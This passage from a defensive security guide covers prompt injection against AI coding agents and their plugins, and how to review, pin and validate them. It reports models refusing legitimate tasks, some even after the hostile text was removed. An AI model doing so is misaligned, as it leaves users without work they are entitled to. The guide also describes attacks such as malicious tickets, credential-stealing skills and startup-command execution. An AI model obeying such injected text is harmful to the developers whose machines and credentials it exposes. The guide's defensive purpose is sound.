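This test is the closest to the hypothetical issue-tracker plugin, since it used real hostile tickets and current models. But each model gave only one response to each item, so the researchers had to judge multi-step attacks by their first step. Zero successes in 43 attempts also do not prove that the true rate is zero, since a model that obeyed 7% of such attacks would have about a one in 20 chance of resisting all 43.

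Some of the resistance came from the models not answering. Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none to 16. This blocks the attack but also leaves the legitimate task undone. Opus also refused six items after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

AI developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. The test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government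 AI institutes, after its models had scored almost perfectly on the previous test.

An earlier card shows that an attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

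Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding did not carry over to every coding agent either. The model followed all five of Pluto Security's texts when the Hookify plugin delivered them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies to injection tests.

Three academic studies tested complete coding agents, which are more relevant to a developer than a bare model. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used a set of standard indirect injections. *CARI* (2026) used attacks that reached the agent while it was working in a software project. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) put hostile text in repository files, and its rows show the results when the user asked the agent to run a project's tests.

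| Study | Coding agent and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *CARI* | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 61.3% |
| *CARI* | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 45.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 11.8% |
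| *Beyond the Payload* | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 appears twice, at 16.7% and 58.7%, so the choice of attacks can change the result more than threefold for the same product and model. The harness also affects the result. GPT-5.4 followed the text in the test files more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In *CARI*, attacks succeeded less often against both commercial agents than against mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness in which they succeeded 84.7% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0% with Sonnet 4.5.

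An agent can also have a low attack rate because it does less work. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code completed the user's task in 36.7% of the attacked cases, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These results can't be meaningfully averaged into one probability because they measure different events. Wang and colleagues took attack texts that another benchmark had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one Qwen model, compared with 41.8% for the team's own attacks. A model's resistance to one kind of plugin output is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

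The studies also define a successful attack differently. *MCPTox* counts an attack as successful if the model requests the harmful call. Li and colleagues counted only attacks that fully achieved their objective, as judged by another model. If every study used the stricter definition, some of the higher rates would fall.

The tests also differ in how much effort the attacker makes. Most of the GitHub attacks predate the replay, and nobody had adjusted them to the models that resisted them. *A2M* let the attacker observe failures and try again, but only against GLM-4.6. The GitHub replay is therefore more relevant to developers who face opportunistic attacks, and the tests with optimised or repeated attempts are more relevant to those who face a determined attacker.

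Permission prompts also affect how often attacks succeed. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on files were more likely to succeed than attacks that ran code, because the agents tested could carry out file operations without the user's confirmation but usually needed approval to run code. *MCPTox* had no approval step, so its rates don't show what would happen if a user read each command in manual mode, or how often a tired user would approve a harmful one.

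Even within one study, an average can hide large differences between harmful actions. In *CARI*, attempts to install an untrusted dependency succeeded at least 93% of the time on both commercial agents, while attempts to add an attacker's SSH key never succeeded on either. An assessor should use the rate for the action she is worried about, if the study gives one.

### The risk from repeated exposure

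A small chance per exposure can become a large one over time. Suppose that the model follows a hostile result with probability *p*, and that it receives *n* such results. If each outcome is independent of the others, the model resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it obeys at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of obeying each hostile result, the chance that it obeys at least one out of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for ten results and over 99% for 500.

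Here *n* counts only the hostile results the plugin returns. At GitHub's average rate, the agent in the earlier example, which reads 25,000 tickets a year, has less than a 1% chance of encountering even one hidden attack. If the model obeys 19% of such attacks, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the replay, the chance that it obeys one in a given year is about 0.14%. But if one attacker submits 100 hostile tickets to the same company, even a model with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of obeying at least one, assuming the attempts are independent.

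Repeated attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for repeated attacks on that model, and later system cards also allow a comparison of predicted and measured success rates. The predicted rates in the table were calculated by applying the formula to the success rate for a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
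|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

In every row, the formula predicts more successes than occurred in the tests, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a model might always obey in 1% of situations and never in the rest. One attempt would then succeed 1% of the time on average, and the chance of at least one success would still be 1% after 100 attempts in the same situation.

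Other kinds of dependence raise the risk above the formula's estimate. An attacker who learns from each failure may improve the next attempt, which raises *p*. One delivery can also count as several exposures. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, points out that an attack can be inserted and activated at different times and in different components. For example, hostile text saved in a skill or a memory file may fail today and work in a later session with a different request.

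If a company's developers all use the same model, plugin and settings, a malicious text that works against one of them will probably work against many. The average number of compromised laptops over several years may be the same as if the risks were independent, but the compromises will tend to happen together.

The developer with the issue tracker most needs to know who can submit tickets and whether anyone has a reason to target her company. If only colleagues can submit them, the tracker may never contain hostile text. If any customer can, and the company is an attractive target, she should assume the model will eventually follow instructions in a hostile ticket, because an attacker needs only one success to copy her cloud credentials.

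## Reviewing a plugin and keeping the reviewed version

A review before installation can keep out a plugin whose own code or instructions are malicious. It won't block a malicious ticket that later arrives through a legitimate plugin, but it can show how much such a ticket could reach. The harder part of the reviewer's job is making sure that the version she read is the one that keeps running.

A reviewer should read the plugin outside the agent, on the repository's web page or in a plain text editor, because opening a trusted folder in a coding agent can run code in that folder before the user enters the first prompt. Leaving the whole review to an agent is also risky, since AI Now Institute's proof-of-concept attack succeeded against agents that were searching code for vulnerabilities.

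### The need and the publisher

The reviewer first decides whether the plugin is worth having, because a plugin that saves one copy-and-paste a week has the same access to the laptop as one the developer uses every hour.

The need for the plugin is also the standard for the rest of the review. Red Hat recommends asking whether the plugin's stated purpose justifies each file, credential or connection it uses. Its example is a skill that checks a project's configuration file but also has the model read cloud credentials, and gives a plausible technical explanation for doing so. The check doesn't require those credentials, whatever the explanation. It helps to write down the plugin's purpose in one sentence before opening the code, because a plausible explanation is harder to reject once the reviewer has started following the author's reasoning.

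The reviewer then has to confirm who published the plugin. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), the security firm Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in one campaign, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. The attackers copied real projects and real developers' profiles, and one account name differed from a known developer's by a single character. One copied repository had 63 stars and 18 forks (copies made by other users), enough to look established at a glance. More than 600 listings for these repositories appeared on public registries, so finding a plugin on several registries does not confirm that it is genuine.

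Coding agents and chatbots were poor judges of whether a repository was legitimate. When Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill, it recommended a legitimate repository but in the same run relayed the installation steps of a malicious one. Gemini and ChatGPT both gave a malicious repository as their first choice for a Walmart MCP server. For an issue-tracker plugin, the reviewer should start at the tracker company's own website and follow its link to the repository.

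Red Hat also suggests spending about five minutes checking how the maintainers work. The reviewer looks at whether a second person approves changes and whether the project publishes numbered releases, gives a contact for security reports, and documents the data that the plugin reads and sends. In a project with one contributor and no reviews, an intruder who takes over that one account can reach every user. Red Hat concedes that a determined attacker could build a repository that passes all of these checks. The checks are more useful for judging the risk that someone will compromise an honest plugin than for judging the author's intentions.

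### Components and code that runs automatically

Next, the reviewer opens the plugin's folders and lists its components, as in the mapping exercise. She needs to examine the files that the installer will download, which may differ from the source code on the repository page. Island's attackers delivered their malware in ZIP files, so someone who read only the visible source could have missed it.

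She then reads whatever starts without a user request. Red Hat puts the session-start hook first because it runs before any interaction, and says it should be boring. A hook that reads credentials or opens a network connection at startup needs an explanation. Monitors and local MCP servers come next.

Pluto Security's *The MCP Debrief* lists four places where hostile code can enter a local server: the package itself, the startup command, the dependencies (other packages that the server loads) and the update channel. The startup command is short and easy to skip, but some startup commands download the newest version of a package each time they run, so the laptop may later run a version that the reviewer never read.

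Datadog Security Labs published a text search that finds many of the settings able to start a process, including startup commands and environment variables. Datadog treats the results as places to investigate and warns that a project may be unsafe even if the search finds nothing, because a setting can refer to a file that the search doesn't cover. The reviewer therefore has to follow each reference until she reaches readable code or a dependency with a fixed version. If a reference leads to a program with no available source, or to deliberately unreadable code, that counts against the plugin.

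### Skills as executable instructions

A skill may contain no code at all and still cause the agent to run commands. Red Hat advises reading it as though it were a program with the user's full permissions. It names four warning signs:

- Reach: the skill directs the model to files or settings outside its stated task, or widens the search to a whole category of files.
- Egress: the skill gives data a way to leave the machine, for instance through a report to a remote service.
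- Priority language: the wording places an instruction above the user's own request, or has the model keep a step from the user.
- Framing: the instruction is in a place that readers tend to skim, such as setup notes or a long example.

Legitimate skills can show most of these signs. A skill that deploys a website has to contact a server and may have to read a credential, so the reviewer still needs the purpose test to tell legitimate skills from malicious ones.

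Red Hat says that an injection has to show at least one of the four. This rule is reasonable for theft but less reliable for sabotage. A skill for writing web forms could include poor advice on checking users' input, and the model would then write vulnerable code without opening an outside file or sending any data. The reviewer has to know enough about web forms to see that the advice is bad.

Some skills also send the model to a web page for further instructions. In a June report on a fake skill that had passed security checks, The Hacker News (2026) advises readers to vet what a skill points to as well as the files it contains. If someone else can edit the page, they can change those instructions after the reviewer has approved the skill.

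### Files, network addresses and the decision

The reviewer now lists every file, environment variable and network address that the plugin uses, with the reason for each. If the maintainers publish a document on data access, she can compare it with her list, and any difference needs an explanation. A fixed network address is easy to find in the code, but Red Hat points out that an address the program assembles while running is much harder to review. Running the plugin in an isolated environment can expose connections that the reviewer missed, but code can behave differently there than on the developer's laptop.

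The review ends in one of three decisions:

- Accept the plugin if the publisher is genuine, every access has a reason, the reviewed version can be fixed in place, and the plugin gets no significant access beyond its needs.
- Restrict it if the purpose is sound but the plugin could reach more than it needs, or if it relays text from outsiders. Most local MCP servers belong here, because by default they run with all of the user's access.
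- Reject it if the publisher can't be confirmed, if important code can't be read, or if the plugin reaches for something its purpose doesn't explain.

### What scanners catch and miss

Automated scanners are designed to do much of this reading in seconds. Researchers usually judge them by precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem) and recall (the share of real problems that produce an alert).

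For *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026), Chen, An and colleagues collected 64,611 unique MCP servers and were able to run and test more than 37,000 of them. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The scanners were inconsistent with one another, and fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. A warning that applies to nearly every server doesn't help anyone choose between them. If 2% of servers were malicious and the scanners flagged all of those, a flagged server would still have only about a 2.06% chance of being malicious.

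Precision also depends on the type of problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked its own scanner against 414 manual labels and found that 56% of the alerts were correct. Precision was 79–93% for problems with a narrow, recognisable pattern, such as a dependency with no fixed version. It was only 17–24% when the answer depended on how the program later used a value. One example is whether outside text reaches a shell, which is one of the things a coding agent's user most needs to know.

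Scanners also miss many malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 of them, ten for each of twelve attack types, and the scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. More recently, Pluto Security, where Perkal leads security research, tested five public MCP scanners against malicious servers, and several reported them as clean or found nothing.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 recorded sessions, in offline mode with its ten built-in sets of pattern rules. The scanner caught 15.9% of the tampered cases and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance. It missed reworded injections. It also checked only the list of tools that each server advertised, so it could not detect a change in the server's code that didn't alter the list.

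Scanners for skills have done somewhat better. *After the Party* (2026) compared three of them on the OpenClaw registry. The best, which uses a language model, found 61% of the problems in a reference set built from 276 cases, so Red Hat's statement that skill files have no automated defence is a little too strong. The three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings they all covered.

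*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found even less overlap among its three scanners. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one and 1.3% by all three. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. Antivirus engines, for example, look for malware in bundled code and can pass a skill whose only fault is in its written instructions. Running several scanners covers more kinds of problems but also produces more false alarms.

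A clean scan result may be only weak evidence that a skill is safe, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 2% of skills are malicious, close to the *ClawdPwned* count for ClawHub, and that a scanner catches 61% of them and correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones (the 90% is an assumption). Out of 10,000 skills, 78 malicious and 8,820 harmless ones would pass. About 0.9% of the skills that passed would be malicious, down from 2% before the scan. With the error rates of Cisco's scanner in the test above, the share would stay at 2%.

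A clean scan may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because attackers can run public scanners on their own plugins and revise them until the warnings disappear. Scanners still help reviewers decide which parts to read, especially for narrow problems like unfixed dependency versions, but a clean result should not replace any step of the review.

### Pinning the reviewed version

Even a perfect review covers only the version reviewed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, the cloud company Vercel's public registry. Attackers published copies of existing skills that at first did nothing malicious. Once the copies had many downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal SSH keys and cloud credentials. One family of these skills reached more than 1.7 million installs, though some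 users will have installed more than one. A user who carefully reviewed an early version would have found nothing wrong, and would have stayed safe only by keeping that version.

Pinning is meant to keep a plugin at the version that was reviewed. Many plugins reach their users through Git, which identifies each saved snapshot of a project by a commit hash, a 40-character string calculated from the project's files and history. Changing a single character in any file produces a different hash. A branch name always refers to the newest commit on that branch. A tag is a label, such as a release number, for one commit, but someone with enough access can move it unless the project has blocked this. Red Hat advises users to install from a tag where they can. The reviewer should also record the commit hash so that she can detect a moved tag.

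A commit hash covers the files in the repository, but not packages that the plugin downloads when it starts, unless a lockfile in the repository records their exact versions and hashes. It doesn't cover web pages or remote servers.

Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. A developer who pinned mcp-atlassian before its maintainers fixed the flaws that Pluto Security found would have stayed vulnerable until she updated the pin. Anyone who pins a plugin therefore has to check regularly for security fixes and review what changed between the old and new commits before updating. Changes to hooks, startup commands, skills and dependencies deserve the most attention.

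Claude Code must have supported pinned plugins by May 2026, because the security firm AIR had working attacks on them that month. Anthropic later repaired the way Claude Code handles pins. An August 2026 Red Hat article was therefore too broad when it said that updates involve no version pinning and no content hash, and that a user who runs the install command again gets whatever is on the default branch.

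Both accounts can be largely right if pins are optional and the marketplace sets them. In AIR's account, the marketplace pins the plugin to a commit and later moves the pin to a newer one. A plugin listed without a pin would still install from the default branch, as Red Hat describes. The reviewer should therefore look for a commit hash in the plugin's marketplace entry and compare it with the commit she read. She should also turn off automatic updates for that plugin if the product allows it. Otherwise the marketplace can replace the version she reviewed with one that only it has reviewed.

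### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

A pin works only if the agent enforces it. In September 2026, AIR published a vulnerability called Plugin4Shell that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents asked for the pinned commit but never checked what they had received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

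The missing check is short. After Git writes the files to disk, the agent would look up which commit they came from and stop the installation if it isn't the pinned commit.

According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the same faulty step also ran during automatic updates, which are on by default in Claude Code and Codex. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the substituted code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without their doing anything. AIR told the four vendors in June 2026. The table lists their responses as of late September.

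| Agent | Vendor's response | What a user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 | Use that version or a later one |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Use that version or a later one |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix | Compare the installed files with the reviewed copy before using the plugin, and again after updates |
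| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it | Stop installing plugins, and move to another agent |

GitHub says its platform already blocks something the attack requires. The researchers reply that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is therefore probably at much lower risk than one whose company runs its own Git server.

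AIR's *Plugin4Shell* states that no marketplace can fix the flaw, because the faulty step happens inside the agent. To exploit it, an attacker must also control a plugin's repository, either by publishing the plugin or by taking over the repository. AIR considers takeovers common. It says that in separate research it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. It also says that a plugin it built as a test spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

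AIR has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product, and it says that companies using both were not affected by Plugin4Shell. The Hacker News pointed out in June that the 26,000 figure came from AIR alone and deserved scepticism. The hijacking figures also come from AIR. The evidence for the vulnerability itself is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response.

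### What an approval should cover

A pin protects the plugin's own repository, but agents also approve individual hooks, servers and folders. After each approval, the harness can detect a change only if it affects what the harness compares the next time it runs.

| What the harness compares | What makes it ask again | What can change without a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A name, such as a server's name or a folder's location | A different name or location | Everything behind the name |
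| A configuration, such as a hook's definition | A different command, argument or address | The script or package that the command runs |
| The hash of one file | Any edit to that file | Other files that it loads |
| Hashes of all the code it calls, including dependencies | Any edit to that code | Remote services, and data that the program reads while running |

When a user approves a hook in Codex, the approval covers the hook's definition but not the contents of the script it runs. Suppose an approved hook runs a script called `check.sh`. If someone changes the definition to run another script, Codex asks the user to review the new definition. If someone instead edits `check.sh`, Codex runs the edited script without asking, because the stored hash covers only the definition.

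A commit pin closes this gap when the script is part of the plugin, because the commit hash covers both files. It doesn't help if the hook runs a script in the developer's own project, where files change often.

Comparing all the code would be safest, but every dependency update would then produce a prompt, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading. A workable compromise for a plugin is to compare the commit hash and the lockfile, and to show the user the differences when either changes.

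### The dispute over folder trust

Claude Code's trust dialog approves a folder, and the approval remains valid even if the folder's contents change. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this against an open-source maintainer who trusted her own project's folder months ago. A stranger proposes a change, and she switches to the stranger's branch to review it. The branch adds an MCP settings file with a startup command. When she opens Claude Code, it runs that command with her access before she types anything. The attack worked even when the user was not signed in to Claude Code.

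The harness never compared the current settings with those that were there when she trusted the folder.

Anthropic responded to the report by saying that this was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches. It compared this with Workspace Trust in the code editor VS Code, which also doesn't ask again after new content arrives. Anthropic said the prompt's threat model doesn't include malicious changes to a repository the user has already trusted.

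The researcher agrees that this describes the design correctly but objects to the design itself. He argues that trusting a repository does not mean trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. He also thinks the comparison with an editor fails, because opening a file in an editor only displays it, while opening an agent in a project can execute what the project contains.

The researcher and Anthropic both overstate what the comparison between editors and agents shows. Editors can run project code too. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, after which VS Code ran a task from the project. This weakens the researcher's contrast, but it also means that criminals already exploit the trust model Anthropic points to.

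The same kind of file got different treatment in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on proposed changes on GitHub. According to Rapid7, versions before 1.0.74 loaded MCP settings from the proposed change, so the change's author could run code on the build machine and steal its secrets. The flaw received a vulnerability number and a fix. The action now restores the settings from the branch the change would be merged into, which the maintainers control. The two cases differ because the action can start without anyone choosing to open the stranger's branch. But a maintainer who opens a branch to review it hasn't yet decided to trust it either.

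It is also unclear how often a second prompt would appear. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks the user to confirm a new MCP server in an interactive session, but Immersive Labs reports that no confirmation appeared. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, found that a repository's own settings could approve its MCP server in advance. This might explain the difference, but the Immersive Labs branch added only the MCP file, not settings. A company that relies on the confirmation should test it on the version it uses.

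Immersive Labs proposes that when the user grants trust, the harness store a hash of every configuration file that can start code. At each launch, it would check the files against those hashes, name any that had changed, and ask the user to grant trust again. The researcher admits that someone with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes and that some users would click through the prompt. Like Codex's hook review, the check would also miss a change to a package if the settings file that starts it stayed the same. It would still have stopped the silent attack in his test.

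Until a product does this, the maintainer can make the comparison herself. Before switching branches, she reads the proposed changes on the hosting site and looks for edits to MCP settings, the `.claude` folder and any other file the agent loads. If she can't tell whether those edits are safe, she opens the branch only in an isolated environment that holds no credentials.

### Remote servers that change without a commit

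A plugin that uses a remote MCP server may contain little more than the server's web address. Pinning the plugin keeps that address the same, but the server's operator can still change the program running there without changing the developer's files or the commit hash.

A reviewer can approve part of the server's behaviour and later check whether it has changed. A stored hash of the tool descriptions would expose a rug pull that rewrites one of them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that the research that formally defined this attack did not measure it on a large scale, so it doesn't show how common the attack is. Tool results can't be checked against a stored hash in the same way, because they can change for legitimate reasons. A ticket lookup should return the ticket's current text, so the same request may correctly give a different answer tomorrow.

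A remote server can also exploit a flaw in the agent itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a case from October 2026. In OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, a malicious remote server could run code on a developer's Windows machine while she was signing in to the server, even if the model followed no instruction from it. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, but it fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33. It published no security advisory, so ordinary vulnerability scanners would not have warned users to update.

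Approving a remote server therefore means trusting its operator for as long as the connection lasts. If the publisher also offers a local version, the developer can read and pin that program, but it runs with her access to the laptop. She can't inspect the remote version, though it normally can't open her files. If her company can set up a sandbox, running the local version inside it is usually better. Otherwise, a remote server run by the tracker company may be safer than an unrestricted local program from someone else, since the tracker company already holds the tickets.

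### A decision on the issue-tracker plugin

The developer can now review the hypothetical issue-tracker plugin. She writes down its purpose as "fetch the text of a ticket when the agent needs it". Suppose her review finds the following.

| Step | Finding | Does the purpose justify it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The agent looks up tickets several times a day | Yes | Continues |
| Publisher | The tracker company's website links to this exact repository, and two people approve each change | Yes | Records the repository's address |
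| Components | One local MCP server with one tool; no hooks or skills | Yes | Continues |
| Automatic code | The startup command downloads the newest package each time | No | Installs the reviewed version and changes the command to run it |
| Tool description | It describes a ticket lookup and nothing else | Yes | Stores a hash of the text |
| Files | The server reads its own settings and an access token | Yes, if the token can only read tickets | Replaces her full-access token with a read-only one |
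| Network | It contacts the tracker and a second address for usage statistics | Only the tracker | Turns off the statistics and blocks the second address |
| Returned text | Any customer can write a ticket | Yes, but outsiders control the text | Treats every ticket as untrusted |

Nothing in these findings suggests that the author is malicious. The automatic download and the usage statistics are common conveniences. She can remove both, but she can't change that customers write the tickets or that the server would start with access to her SSH key and cloud credentials.

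She decides to restrict the plugin. She pins the commit and its dependencies. Before installing the plugin, she limits the server to its own folder and the tracker's address. She also blocks the agent from opening the credential file, because a ticket could lead the model to request it. If she could not set these limits, she would reject the plugin and paste in the tickets herself after reading them. She would also have rejected it if the server's code had opened the credential file, since the server has no reason to do that when fetching a ticket.

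## Validating what a plugin returns

The developer has decided to install the issue-tracker plugin with restrictions and to treat every ticket as untrusted. One way to do this is to put a validator between the plugin's server and the model: a small program that checks each result against fixed rules and passes on only what meets them. A validator can reliably stop malformed or oversized results, but it can't recognise every hostile sentence in an otherwise normal ticket. Stronger designs therefore also limit what the agent can do after reading the ticket.

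### Three questions about a result

A plugin's result needs separate checks for whether it is well formed, whether it is true and whether it may influence an action.

| Question | A failure in the issue-tracker example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | The status field contains a paragraph of text | A schema, which is a machine-readable description of the allowed fields and values |
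| Is it true? | The server reports an open ticket as closed | A comparison with a second source, such as the tracker's website |
| May it influence an action? | The description leads the model to request the cloud credential file | A rule about the action, whatever the text said |

A schema check can confirm that a plugin's result has the right format, but not that it is true. A false result can do harm even if it contains no instructions. For example, if a plugin that checks dependencies reports a vulnerable package as safe, the model may install it. A validator can easily check some facts. If the agent asked for ticket 4821, the validator can require the returned ticket to have that number, but it can't confirm that the customer saw the bug she describes.

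Even if a ticket is well formed and accurate in every detail, its author should not decide which files the agent opens.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires of clients

In MCP, the client is the part of the harness that exchanges messages with a server. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for duties that a client may skip for a good reason. The table combines the main duties from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Overview* (2026).

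| Subject | The client's duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | Check structured results against the schema, if the server supplies one | SHOULD |
| Tool results | Validate them before passing them to the model | SHOULD |
| Tool annotations | Treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | MUST |
| Result type | Treat any type it doesn't recognise as invalid | MUST |
| Schemas that refer to a network address | Leave the address unfetched by default | MUST |
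| Complex schemas | Limit their depth, their size or the time spent on validation | SHOULD |
| Tool calls | Set timeouts, keep logs and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD |

A client can therefore meet every absolute requirement and still pass a ticket to the model unchecked. Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that support for the new version was reaching Claude products in stages. The developer can test whether her version of the client validates results by connecting it to a harmless server that returns a word where its schema specifies a number.

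Validation against the server's schema is weak protection because the server writes the schema. The specification doesn't require a schema, and a malicious or careless server can supply one that accepts any text of any length. The client needs its own, stricter schema. It should also treat a change in the server's schema with the same suspicion as a change in a tool's description.

A client can also validate one copy of a result but give the model another. For compatibility with older clients, a tool that returns structured data should also return it as plain text, and the two copies may differ. In one of the specification's examples, the structured copy is a list of users and the text copy is an English sentence about them. If a client validates the list but gives the model the sentence, the model reads unvalidated text. The client should validate the structured copy, discard the text and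 build the model's input from the validated fields.

Error messages need validating too. Under the specification, clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its request, but attacks through them usually succeeded in Li and Gao's tests. A validator can replace the server's wording with one of a few fixed messages, such as "ticket not found". It can also reject content that a ticket lookup doesn't need, including images, audio, links to local files and requests for the user to fill in a form.

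Annotations are optional labels on a tool. Four of them are yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy data, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) advises clients to assume the worst about a tool without annotations, and warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. A client should skip the confirmation prompt for read-only tools only when the user already has reason to trust the server. The protocol has no standard annotation that marks a result as untrusted, though the maintainers are discussing labels on results, so for now the client has to add its own.

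### Building the validator

The validator checks a result in a fixed order, so that the cheap tests run before the result reaches more complicated code.

1. Identify the source. The validator relies on the connection that the harness opened, such as the pinned startup command. It ignores the name that the server reports for itself, which the protocol does not verify. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, so the harness should add its own prefix for each server.
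2. Limit the size. It rejects a response above a maximum number of bytes before parsing it, and limits the depth of nested data.
3. Check structure and types. Every required field has to be present, with the right type, and there can be no extra fields.
4. Restrict values. The status comes from a short list, and the ticket number matches the request.
5. Neutralise terminal control characters in whatever text remains.
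6. Label that text as untrusted.
7. Reject on failure. If a check fails, or if the validator crashes or runs out of time, nothing from the result reaches the model. The model receives a fixed error message that quotes none of the rejected text.

Route 4 uses control characters, which are numbered 0 to 31 and 127 to 159 in Unicode. The validator can keep line breaks and tabs in a ticket's description and replace the other control characters with a visible symbol, so readers can see that something was there. It has to do this after parsing the JSON, because a control character can appear in JSON as an escape code made of ordinary characters, which the parser converts. Titles should not contain line breaks, because an extra line could look like part of an approval prompt.

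Validation should also cover zero-width characters and characters that reverse the direction of text. Terminals don't treat them as commands, but they can hide or reorder what the user reads. The MCP rules on tools forbid control characters in the names of certain HTTP headers, but not in the text of a result. Servers have a general duty to sanitise their output, but a client can't rely on a malicious server to do so.

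The label in step 6 can be text that the model reads or a record that the harness keeps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to label text for the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Both depend on the model's learned behavior, so neither gives a firm guarantee.

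A record outside the context is more useful, because ordinary code can act on it. In *MCP Colors*, Willison (2025) discusses Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. Applied strictly, this rule would make a coding agent almost useless, since nearly every task needs the shell, which is blue. A milder version suits the developer better. The session runs normally until the first ticket lookup. After that, the harness requires approval for any command that could send data out.

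A developer usually can't change the client inside a commercial agent. In Claude Code, she can put the validator in a hook that runs after the tool call and replaces the result. She can also write a wrapper that starts the server and checks its responses before they reach the agent, which works with other products too. Either way, she should crash the validator on purpose and see what the model receives, because some harnesses may pass on the original result when a check fails to run.

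*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each known type of MCP attack to the earliest part of the system that can stop it. It traces some risks to clients that trust server responses or don't enforce strict schemas, and describes the host application as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. Under this division, the client should check a ticket's form and the host should check the agent's next command.

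### A schema for the issue tracker

A schema for the ticket lookup can be short:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "number": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 999999 },
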